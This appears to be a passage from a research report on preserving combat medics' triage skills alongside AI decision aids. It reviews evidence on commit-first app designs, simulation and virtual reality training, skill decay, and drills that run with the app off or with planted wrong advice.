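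There is better evidence for a different way to protect learning, which is to tell people how much help they have asked for. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between problems, some saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skill. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a full answer. On a test without AI, their odds of answering correctly were 1.5 times as high as those of people who had not seen the message. Giving people more points for using less help made no detectable difference to either result. But the test came at the end of the same session, and *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such research, finds that there is still little evidence on how long these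 effects last.

Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as a proposal that nobody has tested against patient outcomes. Some teachers already use this approach. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a class in which second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after they could use a chatbot.

Committing to a judgment first may not be enough. A medic who knows that the app will check each entry may look less carefully than one working alone. Practice may also teach little if the only feedback is the app's own rating. A commit-first interface may still slow the loss of skill, but nothing yet justifies using it in place of practice with the software off.

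### A sequence for medics

The sequence below would suit the second pass of the new TCCC method. It follows from the experiments above, but nobody has tested it with medics.

1. The medic treats anything that is about to kill the casualty, then examines them. The app shows raw readings such as pulse and blood pressure, but hides its own rating.
2. The medic touches one of three large buttons: urgent, priority or routine. The app selects nothing in advance, because a medic in a hurry would tend to accept whatever was already selected.
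3. The app shows its rating. If it matches the medic's category, the phone vibrates once and the medic moves on.
4. If the two differ, the phone vibrates twice and shows both, with the readings behind the app's rating. The medic touches one button to keep the first choice or another to change it.
5. The app logs the first choice, its own rating, the final choice and the times. Instructors could later use the first choices to track skill.

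The app must calculate its rating without using the medic's entry. In Everett's study, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of the cases, the AI's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had already been given them, compared with 3 per cent when it had not. An app whose rating shifts towards the medic's judgment would appear to confirm it, and the medic would lose the second opinion without noticing.

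Alerting clinicians only when the AI disagrees with them has worked in practice. The German mammography software in Eisemann's study alerted radiologists only when they had called an image normal and the AI strongly disagreed. They accepted a much larger share of these alerts than radiologists did in Fogliato's study, who deferred to the AI in 5 per cent of disagreements. Perhaps radiologists take a rare, specific alert more seriously than a screen with 33 ratings.

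An app such as APPRAISE-HRI, which rates only the risk of bleeding, should prompt the medic only when its rating suggests more urgency than the medic's category. A casualty with a low bleeding risk can still be urgent, for example because of a blocked airway.

### What it would do for 20 casualties

Suppose, for simplicity, that each casualty is either urgent or not. A medic judges 75 per cent of casualties correctly, the app judges 80 per cent correctly, and their errors coincide only by chance. Out of 20 casualties, both would be right on 12 and both wrong on one. They would disagree on the other seven, with the app right on four and the medic on three.

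The benefit then depends on how often the medic corrects a wrong first choice. The table assumes the medic also abandons 6 per cent of right choices when the app disagrees, as the trauma clinicians did.

| Share of wrong choices corrected after a prompt | Where that rate comes from | Casualties sorted correctly out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Veterinary radiologists | 15.0 |
| 23% | Trauma clinicians | 15.7 |
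| 40% | Physicians in the diagnosis study | 16.4 |

The medic alone would sort 15 correctly, and a medic who copied the app would sort 16. A stubborn medic therefore gains nothing from the app, while one who takes the prompts seriously does better than either the medic or the app alone. Training should include both cases in which the app is wrong and cases in which it is right and the medic has to back down. The sequence doesn't help the one casualty whom both misjudge, and the single vibration may make the medic more confident in the mistake.

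The cost in time depends on how quickly the medic can use the phone. The figures below are assumptions.

| Step | Good conditions | Gloves or darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a category for 20 casualties | 2 seconds each, 40 in all | 5 seconds each, 100 in all |
| Notice the app's response | 1 second each, 20 in all | 2 seconds each, 40 in all |
| Settle seven disagreements | 8 seconds each, 56 in all | 15 seconds each, 105 in all |
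| Total | about 2 minutes | about 4 minutes |

Only some of this time is extra, because a medic who saw the rating first would still have to read it and record a category. At the British exercise's pace of roughly 100 seconds per casualty, including urgent treatment, one person would need about 33 minutes for 20 casualties. Two more minutes would add 6 per cent to that, and four would add 12 per cent. A 30-second timer per casualty would be too slow, because it would add ten minutes if the medic stood and waited.

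The experiments differ on whether answering first slows people down. Fogliato's radiologists took about as long either way. Everett's physicians took about a minute longer per case when they answered first, though that could be chance. Among those who followed the instructions exactly, the difference was a minute and a half, on cases that took more than ten minutes. A medic's one-touch entry is a much smaller task than writing out three diagnoses with reasons, as Everett's physicians did.

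The table also leaves out the time it takes to walk back to a casualty. APPRAISE-HRI can take up to ten minutes to produce a rating, so the medic may already be with someone else when the rating differs from their own. The app could delay showing the disagreement until the medic has finished with that person, unless the rating suggests that the earlier casualty is in immediate danger. If the medic has to cross a field to reassess the earlier casualty, the check will take far longer than eight seconds.

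### Careless entries, gloves and darkness

A medic can defeat the sequence by touching any button to reveal the rating, and so see the advice before making a judgment. Careless answers are common when little is at stake. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Medics have more reason to be careful, but tired people under pressure also look for shortcuts.

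Some careless entries would be visible in the log. A medic who marks every casualty as urgent, or enters a category within a second of opening each record, is probably not judging. In training, instructors could score the first choice against the casualty's actual injuries, so that a careless entry counts as an error. Maier's results suggest that telling medics how often they relied on the app might work better than awarding points. Using the log for discipline could backfire, since medics who expect punishment for changing an answer have another reason to keep a wrong one.

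In the main experiments on the order of judgment and advice, people worked at a screen with their hands free. Medics may be wearing wet gloves, and a lit screen can give away their position at night. Three raised buttons on the side of the device would let them enter a category by touch, and vibrations would signal the result without light. Speaking the category would leave their hands free but may fail in noise. If medics can't enter it reliably in the dark, the app will log wrong first choices and report false disagreements, and they will soon stop using it.

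### When to skip the step

If a casualty is bleeding to death, the medic should apply a tourniquet before using the phone. No rating could change that decision, and even a two-second entry takes a hand off the wound. The same goes for a blocked airway. The app should require no input on the first pass. The medic can enter the category later, and the app should mark that entry as after treatment.

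If a casualty the medic has already sorted starts to deteriorate, the app should raise the alarm at once, without waiting for the medic to enter a new judgment. Withholding the alarm to prevent bias would delay treatment, and the medic could miss a problem the software had detected.

The medic also needs a way to skip the initial judgment and see the rating immediately, for example when handing the phone to a soldier with no medical training. If skipping is too easy, medics will skip whenever they are busy, which is when wrong advice is hardest to spot. One compromise is to let them skip freely in real events and to log each skip, but to allow skipping in exercises only for casualties who need immediate treatment.

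## How well do simulation and virtual reality maintain triage skill?

Simulation raises triage scores straight after training, and virtual reality seems to work about as well as live exercises or classroom practice. But few researchers have retested people months later, or checked whether they triage real casualties better. Medics depend on simulation anyway, because real mass-casualty events are too rare to practise on. Simulation is the most advanced training most US Army medics get before deployment, according to *Enhancing the Utility and Effectiveness of Combat Medic Simulation* (Julian, Sotomayor and colleagues, 2014).

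### What each kind of simulation can train

In a tabletop exercise, trainees read each casualty's injuries and vital signs on a card and choose a category. In screen-based cases, they do the same on an ordinary computer, often as a game. Mannequins range from plain dummies to models that simulate breathing and bleeding. In live exercises, actors wear make-up wounds and behave like casualties. In virtual reality, a headset replaces the trainee's view with a computer-generated scene, while mixed reality adds computer-generated elements to real surroundings.

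The table shows what each type can train. Some entries are inferences from how the simulations work.

| Type | Trains well | Trains poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop cards | Rules, categories and discussion of who goes first | Finding physical signs, working under pressure |
| Screen-based cases | Many quick decisions with immediate feedback | Touch, equipment, carrying casualties |
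| Mannequins | Tourniquets, airways, and pulse checks if the model has a pulse | Conversation, distress, large numbers of casualties |
| Live exercises with actors | Teamwork, radio use, moving casualties | Abnormal pulse and skin, frequent repetition |
| Virtual reality | Sorting a group in a noisy, confusing scene | Touch, carrying casualties, usually teamwork |
| Mixed reality | Virtual casualties or data combined with real tools and colleagues | Depends on the design |

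Simulators of the same type can differ greatly. In *Developing Criteria to Compare Military Medical Trauma Simulations Across Modalities*, Bailey, Brannick and colleagues (2023) had 33 experienced medics examine 27 simulators. The medics checked which steps of a task each one included, what trainees could see, hear and feel, and whether trainees could make mistakes. If a simulator won't let a trainee put a needle in the wrong place, it can't show whether the trainee knows the right one. Similarly, a triage program that prompts the trainee to check breathing and then pulse can't show whether the trainee would remember those steps at a roadside, where nobody will give prompts.

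Bailey and colleagues also cite a NATO report that found no conclusive evidence that any one type is best. Their own list of 12 tasks ranged from tourniquets to surgical airways but did not include sorting a group of casualties.

### Practice with more than two casualties

A 2024 American training paper reports that the Army's standard course requires a medic to handle only two trauma casualties. The real events that special operations medics described to Rush and colleagues had a median of 15 casualties and three medics. At five minutes per casualty, a medic working alone would reach the fifteenth after 70 minutes, so a medic who has practised with only two has never had to leave anyone waiting that long.

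A certificate guarantees only that a medic has met the two-casualty minimum, though some medics practise with more. A news page from Fort Indiantown Gap, a National Guard training site in Pennsylvania, describes a live mass-casualty drill in May 2024 that ended a course for soldiers moving into the 68W job. Julian and colleagues report that instructors there film the trainees and review the recording with them.

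Large live exercises are hard to repeat. *Experiences of caring for large numbers of fallen service members* describes Sweden's Aurora 26 exercise, in which troops moved about 100 simulated wounded and dead from an archipelago at night, under simulated fire. The casualties, represented by mannequins and weighted body bags, then went through triage and medical assessment. *Feasibility and perceived educational value of extended reality trauma simulation* describes NATO's large medical exercises as the most realistic training available, but expensive and infrequent.

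Cheaper methods can also provide larger numbers. *Low-Fidelity, In Situ, Accessible Pediatric Mass Casualty Incident Simulation* describes two sessions in which hospital and ambulance staff triaged life-size drawings of injured children. They chose the right category for 19 of the 20 patients and took a median of just over a minute for each. *A Low-Cost, Low-Tech Virtual Mass Casualty Training Simulation for Undergraduate Medical Education* (Kolb, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise run for medical students over Zoom with an online whiteboard.

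Virtual reality can let medics practise triage repeatedly and on many casualties. The U.S. Army's *Womack’s Virtual Battlefield Preps Lifesavers for Real Combat* describes a headset system at an Army hospital that includes mass-casualty scenes. In another system's simulated subway bombing, people took an average of 7.8 minutes to triage and treat 11 casualties. A medic who did that once a month would sort 132 casualties a year. But the program's library had only 20 casualties, so the medic would soon start to recognise them.

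### What soldiers learned from a 22-minute video

Training a group to sort many casualties on paper takes very little time. In 2025, Kelly tested 128 non-medical soldiers at Fort Bragg, none of whom had a current emergency medical technician certificate. The soldiers sorted the same 15 casualties on paper before and after watching the SALT video. Kelly then scaled the results to an event with 50 casualties.

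| | Before the video | After the video | Out of 50, before | Out of 50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.3% | 82.1% | 24 | 41 |
| Over-triage | 28.0% | 9.9% | 14 | 5 |
| Under-triage | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5 | 3 |
| Critical error | 12.9% | 1.9% | 6 | 1 |

Some counts don't add up to 50 because of rounding. A critical error is one that risks death or permanent harm, such as giving a "dead" label to a casualty who could be saved. The drop from six critical errors to one may matter more than the rise in overall accuracy.

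The last two columns apply the percentages to 50 hypothetical casualties, so they don't allow for fatigue, confusion or supplies running out. Kelly's study had no comparison group, and seeing the same scenarios twice may have helped the soldiers. But Kelly never told them the right answers, so practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 34 points.

The second test came on the same day, so the gain may not last. Medics would probably also gain less, because they know more and should start with a higher score.

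The soldiers then took a TCCC course that ended with a live mass-casualty exercise, and 117 of them answered written questions about it. Kelly reports that SALT helped them think about the whole scene instead of concentrating on one casualty. Some still worried about expectant casualties, or about when to recategorize a casualty whose condition had changed. One complained that "there isn't enough time, ever, to train skills like medical" when leaders don't make it a priority. These answers describe how prepared the soldiers felt, but Kelly did not measure how well they triaged in the exercise.

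### Virtual reality against classroom and live training

The best recent trial found a modest advantage for virtual reality over a tabletop exercise. In *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness*, Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 83 Thai paramedic students to one or the other. All the students heard a 20-minute lecture. One group then did a 40-minute tabletop exercise in teams of four, while the other spent 10 minutes learning to use the headset and 30 minutes triaging alone in virtual reality.

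A week later, each student triaged ten actors using three methods. Sieve and START are quick first checks, and Sort is a slower second check that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness.

| Method | Score, tabletop | Score, virtual reality | Time, tabletop | Time, virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | 8.5 | 8.7 | 34 seconds | 35 seconds |
| START | 10.9 | 13.1 | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
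| Sort | 12.1 | 14.4 | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

Only the difference in Sort scores was statistically significant. Participants earned points for following each step in the right order as well as for choosing the right category, so the scores don't show how many casualties each group over-triaged or under-triaged.

Individual practice, rather than the headset, may have caused the gain in Sort. Students in virtual reality made every decision themselves, while those at the table shared cases with three others. Giving each student a separate set of cards might have worked just as well. Chumvanichaya had helped to develop the virtual reality program. The researchers did not hide from the assessors which training each student had received, and they did not compare costs.

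Older trials also found small differences or none. *Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several of them for a German treatment guideline, including those by Andreatta, Knight, Mills and their colleagues.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreatta, 2010 | 15 junior doctors | Virtual reality or a live drill | Rated 3.55 and 3.47 out of 5 |
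| Knight, 2010 | 91 doctors, nurses and paramedics | Screen-based game or card sorting | 72% and 55% sorted all eight casualties correctly |
| Mills, 2020 | 29 paramedic students | Virtual reality and a live exercise | 8.0 and 8.5 casualties labelled correctly |

Andreatta's trial had only 15 people, so it could have detected only a very large difference. Suda and colleagues also note that the Knight and Mills trials had direct financial conflicts of interest. In the Mills trial, every student did both the virtual reality and live exercises, and the researchers compared their scores. The trial therefore suggests that the two are about equally difficult, but not that people learn equally well from them.

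The guideline recommends exercises or virtual training to improve triage. The vote for this recommendation was unanimous, but the guideline describes the evidence as unsatisfactory.

In *Virtual reality and live scenario simulation*, 53 medical students did a triage exercise either live or in virtual reality on the first day of a course, then switched formats on the third. Triage accuracy rose from 58 per cent on the first day to 84 per cent on the third in the live exercise, and from 52 to 92 per cent in virtual reality. The course clearly helped, whichever exercise came first. The researchers suggest that the final scores were higher in virtual reality because the live exercise was more stressful. If so, an instructor who tests medics only in a headset may overestimate how well they would do in the field.

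The largest recent study used virtual reality as a test. Kman, Way and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, gave 282 ambulance staff, junior doctors and medical students a short lecture on SALT, then put them in the virtual subway bombing. Participants chose the right category for 75.8 per cent of casualties, over-triaged 10 per cent, under-triaged 8.7 per cent and made critical errors on another 3.5 per cent. Kman and colleagues did not compare the simulator with another kind of training or retest anyone later.

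People usually like virtual reality training, but their approval is weak evidence that it works. In *Learner evaluation of an immersive virtual reality mass casualty incident simulator*, 95 per cent of 375 users recommended it for other first responders. The Thai students also rated their confidence higher after virtual reality than after the tabletop exercise (4.74 versus 4.24 out of 5), although they scored clearly better on only one of the three methods.

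### Skill months later

Most of these results were measured on the day of training or soon after. *Extended reality training for mass casualty incidents* (Cardós-Alonso, Otero-Varela and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of virtual, augmented and mixed reality with 739 participants. Ten of the 14 studies that assessed whether the training worked found that it did. Only four of the 18 studies followed up with participants.

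Those four studies provide little evidence of lasting triage skill. In one, researchers retested people after two weeks. In another, they tested knowledge after two months, but the virtual reality group had received training beyond the online lesson that everyone took. In the third, fewer than half of the students took the follow-up test three to six months later. In the fourth, researchers phoned students after 18 months and asked about their attitudes and confidence.

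Research on resuscitation suggests that people also forget what they learn in virtual reality. *Virtual Reality for Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Healthcare Professionals Training* describes a trial that compared virtual reality, video and a control group for teaching newborn resuscitation. Six months later, only 28 per cent of the virtual reality group passed a test of giving breaths with a bag and mask, compared with 25 per cent of the video group and 22 per cent of the control group. Since the course, the pass rate had fallen by 15 points in the virtual reality group, 21 in the video group and 27 in the control group, so virtual reality may have slowed forgetting slightly.

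The most useful long-term follow-up of triage skill used simple dummies. Dittmar, Wolf and colleagues (2018), in *Primary mass casualty incident triage*, taught German ambulance staff and volunteers a method similar to START in a four-hour course. The trainees worked in pairs, and each led the triage of ten dummies with cards that listed their injuries and vital signs. The researchers retested them about 15 months after the course, then gave them a 45-minute refresher lecture before a second retest at about 25 months.

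| | After the course | About 15 months later | After the refresher lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 84% | 77% | 86% |
| Under-triage | 10% | 19% | 5% |
| Over-triage | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Passed the overall test | 91% | 50% | 89% |

The fall in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the rises in under-triage and over-triage were statistically significant. Among professional paramedics, accuracy fell from 84 to 71 per cent, then rose to 88 per cent after the lecture. The pass rate fell further than accuracy because passing required 90 points out of 100 for the whole procedure, including communication and treatment.

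People made these errors with the written method in front of them, so a card doesn't fully replace practice, though it can still help a great deal. In a 2017 study by Cuttance and colleagues, which Suda reviewed, ambulance staff averaged 47 per cent with no help, 76 per cent after a refresher and 90 per cent with a memory card. Staff who had both the refresher and the card averaged 89 per cent, no better than with the card alone.

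The German refresher was a lecture, which suggests that units don't always need an elaborate simulation to restore triage skill. However, fewer people took each later test, and no volunteers took the last one. The paramedics' recovery is more convincing evidence because it comes from comparing people with the same job. Dittmar and colleagues recommend a yearly refresher, but they did not test anyone between the course and 15 months, by which time skill may already have fallen too far. They also couldn't tell how long the lecture's benefit lasted.

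Regular practice may prevent some of this loss. Suda's review includes a 2017 trial by Cicero and colleagues in which 26 ambulance staff and students played a triage video game every week for 13 weeks. At a drill afterwards, their median accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for 21 people who had no triage training during those weeks. Weekly play is closer to skill maintenance than a single lesson is. But the trial was small and compared the game only with no practice, so weekly practice with cards might have worked as well.

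### What carries over to real casualties

None of the 18 studies that Cardós-Alonso and colleagues reviewed measured whether patients did better. Researchers can't plan a real mass-casualty event, and during one nobody has time to record whether each patient was given the right triage category. The case that skills learned in simulation carry over to real triage therefore depends on how closely the simulation matches the work.

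Triage scores can be lower in a live exercise than on paper. In the 2013 study by Risavi and colleagues, which found that START skills declined within six months, 45 emergency staff triaged both written cases and casualties played by actors. They recognised 92 per cent of immediate casualties on paper and 91 per cent with actors, but their accuracy for delayed casualties was 58 per cent on paper and 45 per cent with actors. Kman's participants also had the most trouble with delayed casualties, and got only half of them right. Kelly's 82 per cent came from a paper test, so the same soldiers might score lower with people in front of them.

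TCCC's new method might avoid some of these errors on its first pass, because the medic only has to separate urgent casualties from the rest. None of these trials tested that method.

**Stress.** Students in the Mills trial said that virtual reality matched the sights and sounds of a live exercise but not its emotion or human contact. In another study that Cardós-Alonso reviewed, background noise and radio traffic made trainees more anxious. Designers can add both cheaply. Trainees in any simulation know that nobody will die, so a medic's performance would probably suffer more under fire than in even a stressful exercise.

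**Pulse and skin.** START and SALT both require the medic to check for a wrist pulse. The German dummies came with the pulse result on a card, and students in the Thai program read blood pressure from a virtual monitor. Actors can imitate confusion or fast breathing, but a healthy actor has a normal pulse and warm skin, so an instructor has to tell the trainee what the casualty's pulse and skin would feel like. A medic could do well in all these tests and still miss a weak pulse when their own hands are cold. Mannequins with a pulse and supervised work with real patients can each train part of this skill.

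In the virtual subway, 77 per cent of participants controlled all the life-threatening bleeding. They used handheld controllers, so this shows that they chose the right treatment but not that they could tighten a real tourniquet. Most of the medics Nichols and Noury tested got that step wrong. Cardós-Alonso and colleagues likewise found virtual reality more useful for practising decisions than hand skills.

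**Teamwork and movement.** Only four of the 18 reviewed studies trained different health professions together, and many systems put one person alone in the scene. A medic has to direct other soldiers, report numbers by radio and decide who gets the first stretcher. Carrying casualties also takes time and tires the people who are treating them. Live exercises can include all of this, but they give trainees little practice in noticing casualties who get worse if the actors are walking around normally an hour later.

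Some evidence suggests that virtual scores reflect real ability. In Kman's study, ambulance staff triaged more accurately and faster than the medical trainees, and 87 per cent of the staff controlled all the life-threatening bleeding, compared with 50 per cent of the trainees. This is consistent with the simulator measuring skills that people use at work. But someone whose score improves in the simulator may not improve at work, because practice can teach people how to use the program. Baetzner, a researcher at Heidelberg University, notes that there is still no systematic validation of performance measures for virtual mass-casualty training. Until there is, a rising score in the headset is better evidence of progress if the medic also improves with actors or mannequins.

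## How should unaided training and manual drills be organised?

Medics should pass a triage test without the software before their unit issues it to them. After that, they should practise regularly with the software off, and some drills should have it give wrong advice. Experiments directly support only the drills with wrong advice, and the main experiments tested people on the same day they trained. Most of the other recommendations come from expert opinion. Units should also keep testing unaided performance, because practising without the software may not be enough to preserve skill.

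### Qualifying without the software

A unit could withhold a triage app until each medic reaches a set standard without it. Later drills would then refresh a skill that every medic had already learned, and the unit would know how well its medics triaged before they used the app.

Mori, Kopylov and colleagues make a similar recommendation for endoscopists in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a 2026 position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. It states that clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard procedures, and 93 per cent of the experts who voted agreed. But Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence directly supports this requirement. They make no recommendation on whether trainees should start using AI at the beginning of their training or after learning the basics.

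The case for testing medics unaided is mainly practical, since an app could fail on the first day of a deployment. But an unaided test won't stop medics from following wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had engineering students spend about four hours learning to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, including how to diagnose its faults by hand. Only those who passed a 45-minute test the next day went on to use an automated aid. Of these 88 students, 11 followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of the 11 had looked at all the readings needed to tell that it was wrong.

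A reasonable standard for medics would be to choose the right category for at least 32 of 40 simulated casualties (80 per cent). The American paramedics and the soldiers who watched the SALT video scored above that on average in written tests. Too many weak medics would pass a shorter test. Someone whose true accuracy is 70 per cent has a 24 per cent chance of scoring 80 per cent or more on 20 casualties, but only an 11 per cent chance on 40. Instructors should also fail anyone who labels a casualty "dead" who could be saved, whatever their total score.

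### Drills with the software off

Airlines have long had to plan for manual practice, because pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including recovering from a stall and flying without a reliable airspeed reading. On ordinary flights, it encourages manual flying but does not require a set amount. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

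*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) wrongly states that the FAA mandates minimum manual flying hours, and treats this as a precedent for medicine. In its survey of 118 lung specialists, 84 per cent wanted training sessions without AI and 70 per cent supported formal rules, including a minimum number of unaided procedures. The survey measured opinions, not skill, and few of the specialists' hospitals made much use of AI for lung procedures yet.

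The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines advice that would also suit medics. Airlines should include unexpected exercises, because pilots may do well in familiar ones without being able to handle anything else. Exercises should also run to a natural end, because a pilot who flies only the last few miles by hand hasn't shown that they can manage the whole approach. Similarly, a medic who sorts five cards after the app fails hasn't shown that they can sort a whole scene, recheck the casualties and fill the vehicles. The FAA also tells airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence. Its advice draws on studies of accidents and incidents, which can expose weak manual skills but can't show how much practice would have prevented them.

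European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages manual flying but asks airlines to define when pilots may do it, then use flight data to check whether it leads to more deviations. Medics need similar limits. They should practise without their triage app in exercises, not in a real mass-casualty event where it could help.

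The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that a quota of unaided work might not preserve skill. After the endoscopists began using AI, they still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, yet they found adenomas in a smaller share of those patients than before. The cause is uncertain, and the Japanese endoscopists, who also alternated between aided and unaided colonoscopies, showed no decline. Whatever the cause, endoscopists would be unlikely to notice such a fall without monitoring.

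Mori and colleagues recommend monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI, and say hospitals may consider removing the AI if results get worse. They say a period without AI might also be needed to see how it has affected doctors' own abilities. For medics, this means scoring some of their unaided practice as well as counting the hours.

### Drills with wrong advice

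In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues that units should train for AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong, just as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. Hay also wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where soldiers are tired and communications are poor. The essay is an opinion piece, but laboratory experiments support part of its argument.

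Reichenbach and colleagues warned all 88 students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check every diagnosis. Half then saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had only been warned.

The benefit may not have lasted long. The students worked with the aid for either half an hour or two hours before the final error, and the difference was much smaller after two hours.

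| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, after seeing an earlier error | Followed it, after only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5, over half an hour | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| 20, over two hours | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

After two hours, the groups differed by only one student. Those who had seen an early error checked more thoroughly throughout, looking at 97 per cent of the necessary readings against the others' 92 per cent. But the experiment was too small to show whether this still prevented errors by the end.

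Meeting one kind of error may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students on a similar simulator. In training, about half of them met two faults that the aid failed to flag, while the rest were only warned. When the aid missed another fault later that day, 18 per cent of the first group failed to respond in time, compared with 80 per cent of the second. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 18 and 22 per cent. The second group had apparently learned about as much from a single real failure as the first had from the training.

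The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. Drills for medics should therefore include both kinds of error. For example, the app might rate a bleeding casualty as low risk and fail to flag a quiet one behind a wall.

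Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two experiments don't contradict this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some students still made errors after training. All the participants in the experiments were engineering students, so clinicians might respond differently.

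Too many planted errors could make medics distrust good advice. In Reichenbach's study, students who saw the aid make one early error trusted it much less, and their trust never fully caught up with that of the other students. In a drill with 15 casualties, the app could be wrong about two and right about the rest, including some whom medics tend to misjudge. Medics might still check carefully only in drills, and the experiments can't rule this out because people were trained and tested in the same session. The drill version of the app needs a conspicuous label so that nobody uses a planted rating on a real patient.

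### Feedback on every decision

Medics can learn from a planted error only if they find out about it. In Reichenbach's simulator, an alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. Bahner and colleagues told students after each training unit how well they had detected faults. Neither experiment had a group that saw the same errors without feedback, so neither can show how much the feedback helped.

Medics rarely get feedback on real casualties, but in a drill the instructor can give it after each decision. With a commit-first app, the instructor could also see from the log whether the app caused a mistake, corrected one or made no difference. In a scored test, the instructor should wait until the end, because earlier feedback would help medics with the remaining casualties.

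Monitoring can discourage practice if people fear the consequences. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, in which respondents reported that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they worry that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. Thirty per cent of respondents also said they knew little about their pilots' manual skills. An army could reduce medics' fear of being monitored by showing practice scores only to the medic and the instructor, and basing qualification decisions only on formal tests.

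### How strong is the support for each proposal?

Hospitals were also introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment, Diaz (2026) reported in October in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, an American hospital group, reviews every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Eric Poon of Duke Health told the Newsweek event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", as Tanner reports. An army could follow Banner's approach and ask which skill an app might displace, and when recruits will practise that skill, before adding the app to a course. But hospitals' use of a safeguard does not show that it preserves skill.

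| Proposal | Supporters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a standard unaided first | Mori and colleagues | Expert opinion |
| Practise with the software off | FAA, EASA, most specialists surveyed by Marchi and Corbetta | Accident studies and expert opinion |
| Meet wrong advice in drills | Hay | Same-day experiments with students |
| Monitor performance over time | Mori and colleagues, most specialists surveyed by Marchi and Corbetta | Expert opinion, prompted partly by the Polish results |
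| Review tools before trainees use them | Banner Health | Hospital policy |

### A sample year

The schedule below is for a unit of 30 full-time medics who are about to receive a triage app. The intervals are judgments based on the evidence about forgetting, and nobody has tested the schedule as a whole.

| When | What | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app arrives | Qualification test with 40 casualties | 1 hour | Shows that each medic can triage without it |
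| A week later, still without the app | Baseline test with 20 new casualties | 30 minutes | Gives a fairer starting point than the qualification score |
| Eight months of the year | Ten casualties on cards or a screen, app off, feedback after each | 15 minutes each | Triage scores can fall within one or two months |
| Every three months | Fifteen casualties with two planted errors, after which the app fails partway through | 1 hour each | Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts, and rare procedures need practice about this often |
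| Months 6 and 12 | Unannounced test with 20 new casualties, app off | 30 minutes each | Can reveal a decline within half a year without taking too much time |
| Once a year | Live exercise with actors, in which the app fails without warning | 4 hours | Practises teamwork and carrying casualties, but costs too much to repeat often |

The separate baseline matters because some medics will pass the qualification test partly by luck. Their average score would probably fall on the next test even if they had lost no skill, and the unit could mistake the drop for deskilling.

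In months 6 and 12, the unaided test should come before the longer drill, so that the drill doesn't raise the scores. During the drill, the app fails while medics are using it, so that instructors can see whether the medics then briefly search less carefully, as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

Medics should also repeat the qualification test in the month before a deployment and after any absence of several months. If unaided scores stay steady for a year, the unit could try short drills every two months and spend the time saved on treatment skills.

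### Detecting a decline

Suppose the medics average 80 per cent on the baseline test and 70 per cent six months later. They may have lost skill, or the difference may be chance. The number of casualty decisions needed in each period to tell is:

decisions per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the unit an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

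This formula treats every decision as independent. But a medic who misunderstands one rule will make the same mistake repeatedly, so 20 decisions by one medic tell the unit less than one decision by each of 20 medics. A standard correction multiplies the total by:

1 + (decisions per medic − 1) × correlation between decisions by the same medic

If we assume the correlation is 0.05, 20 decisions per medic give a multiplier of 1.95, so the unit needs about 566 decisions in each period. Thirty medics with 20 casualties each would make 600, which is just enough. Retesting the same medics may reduce the number needed, because steady differences between them cancel out.

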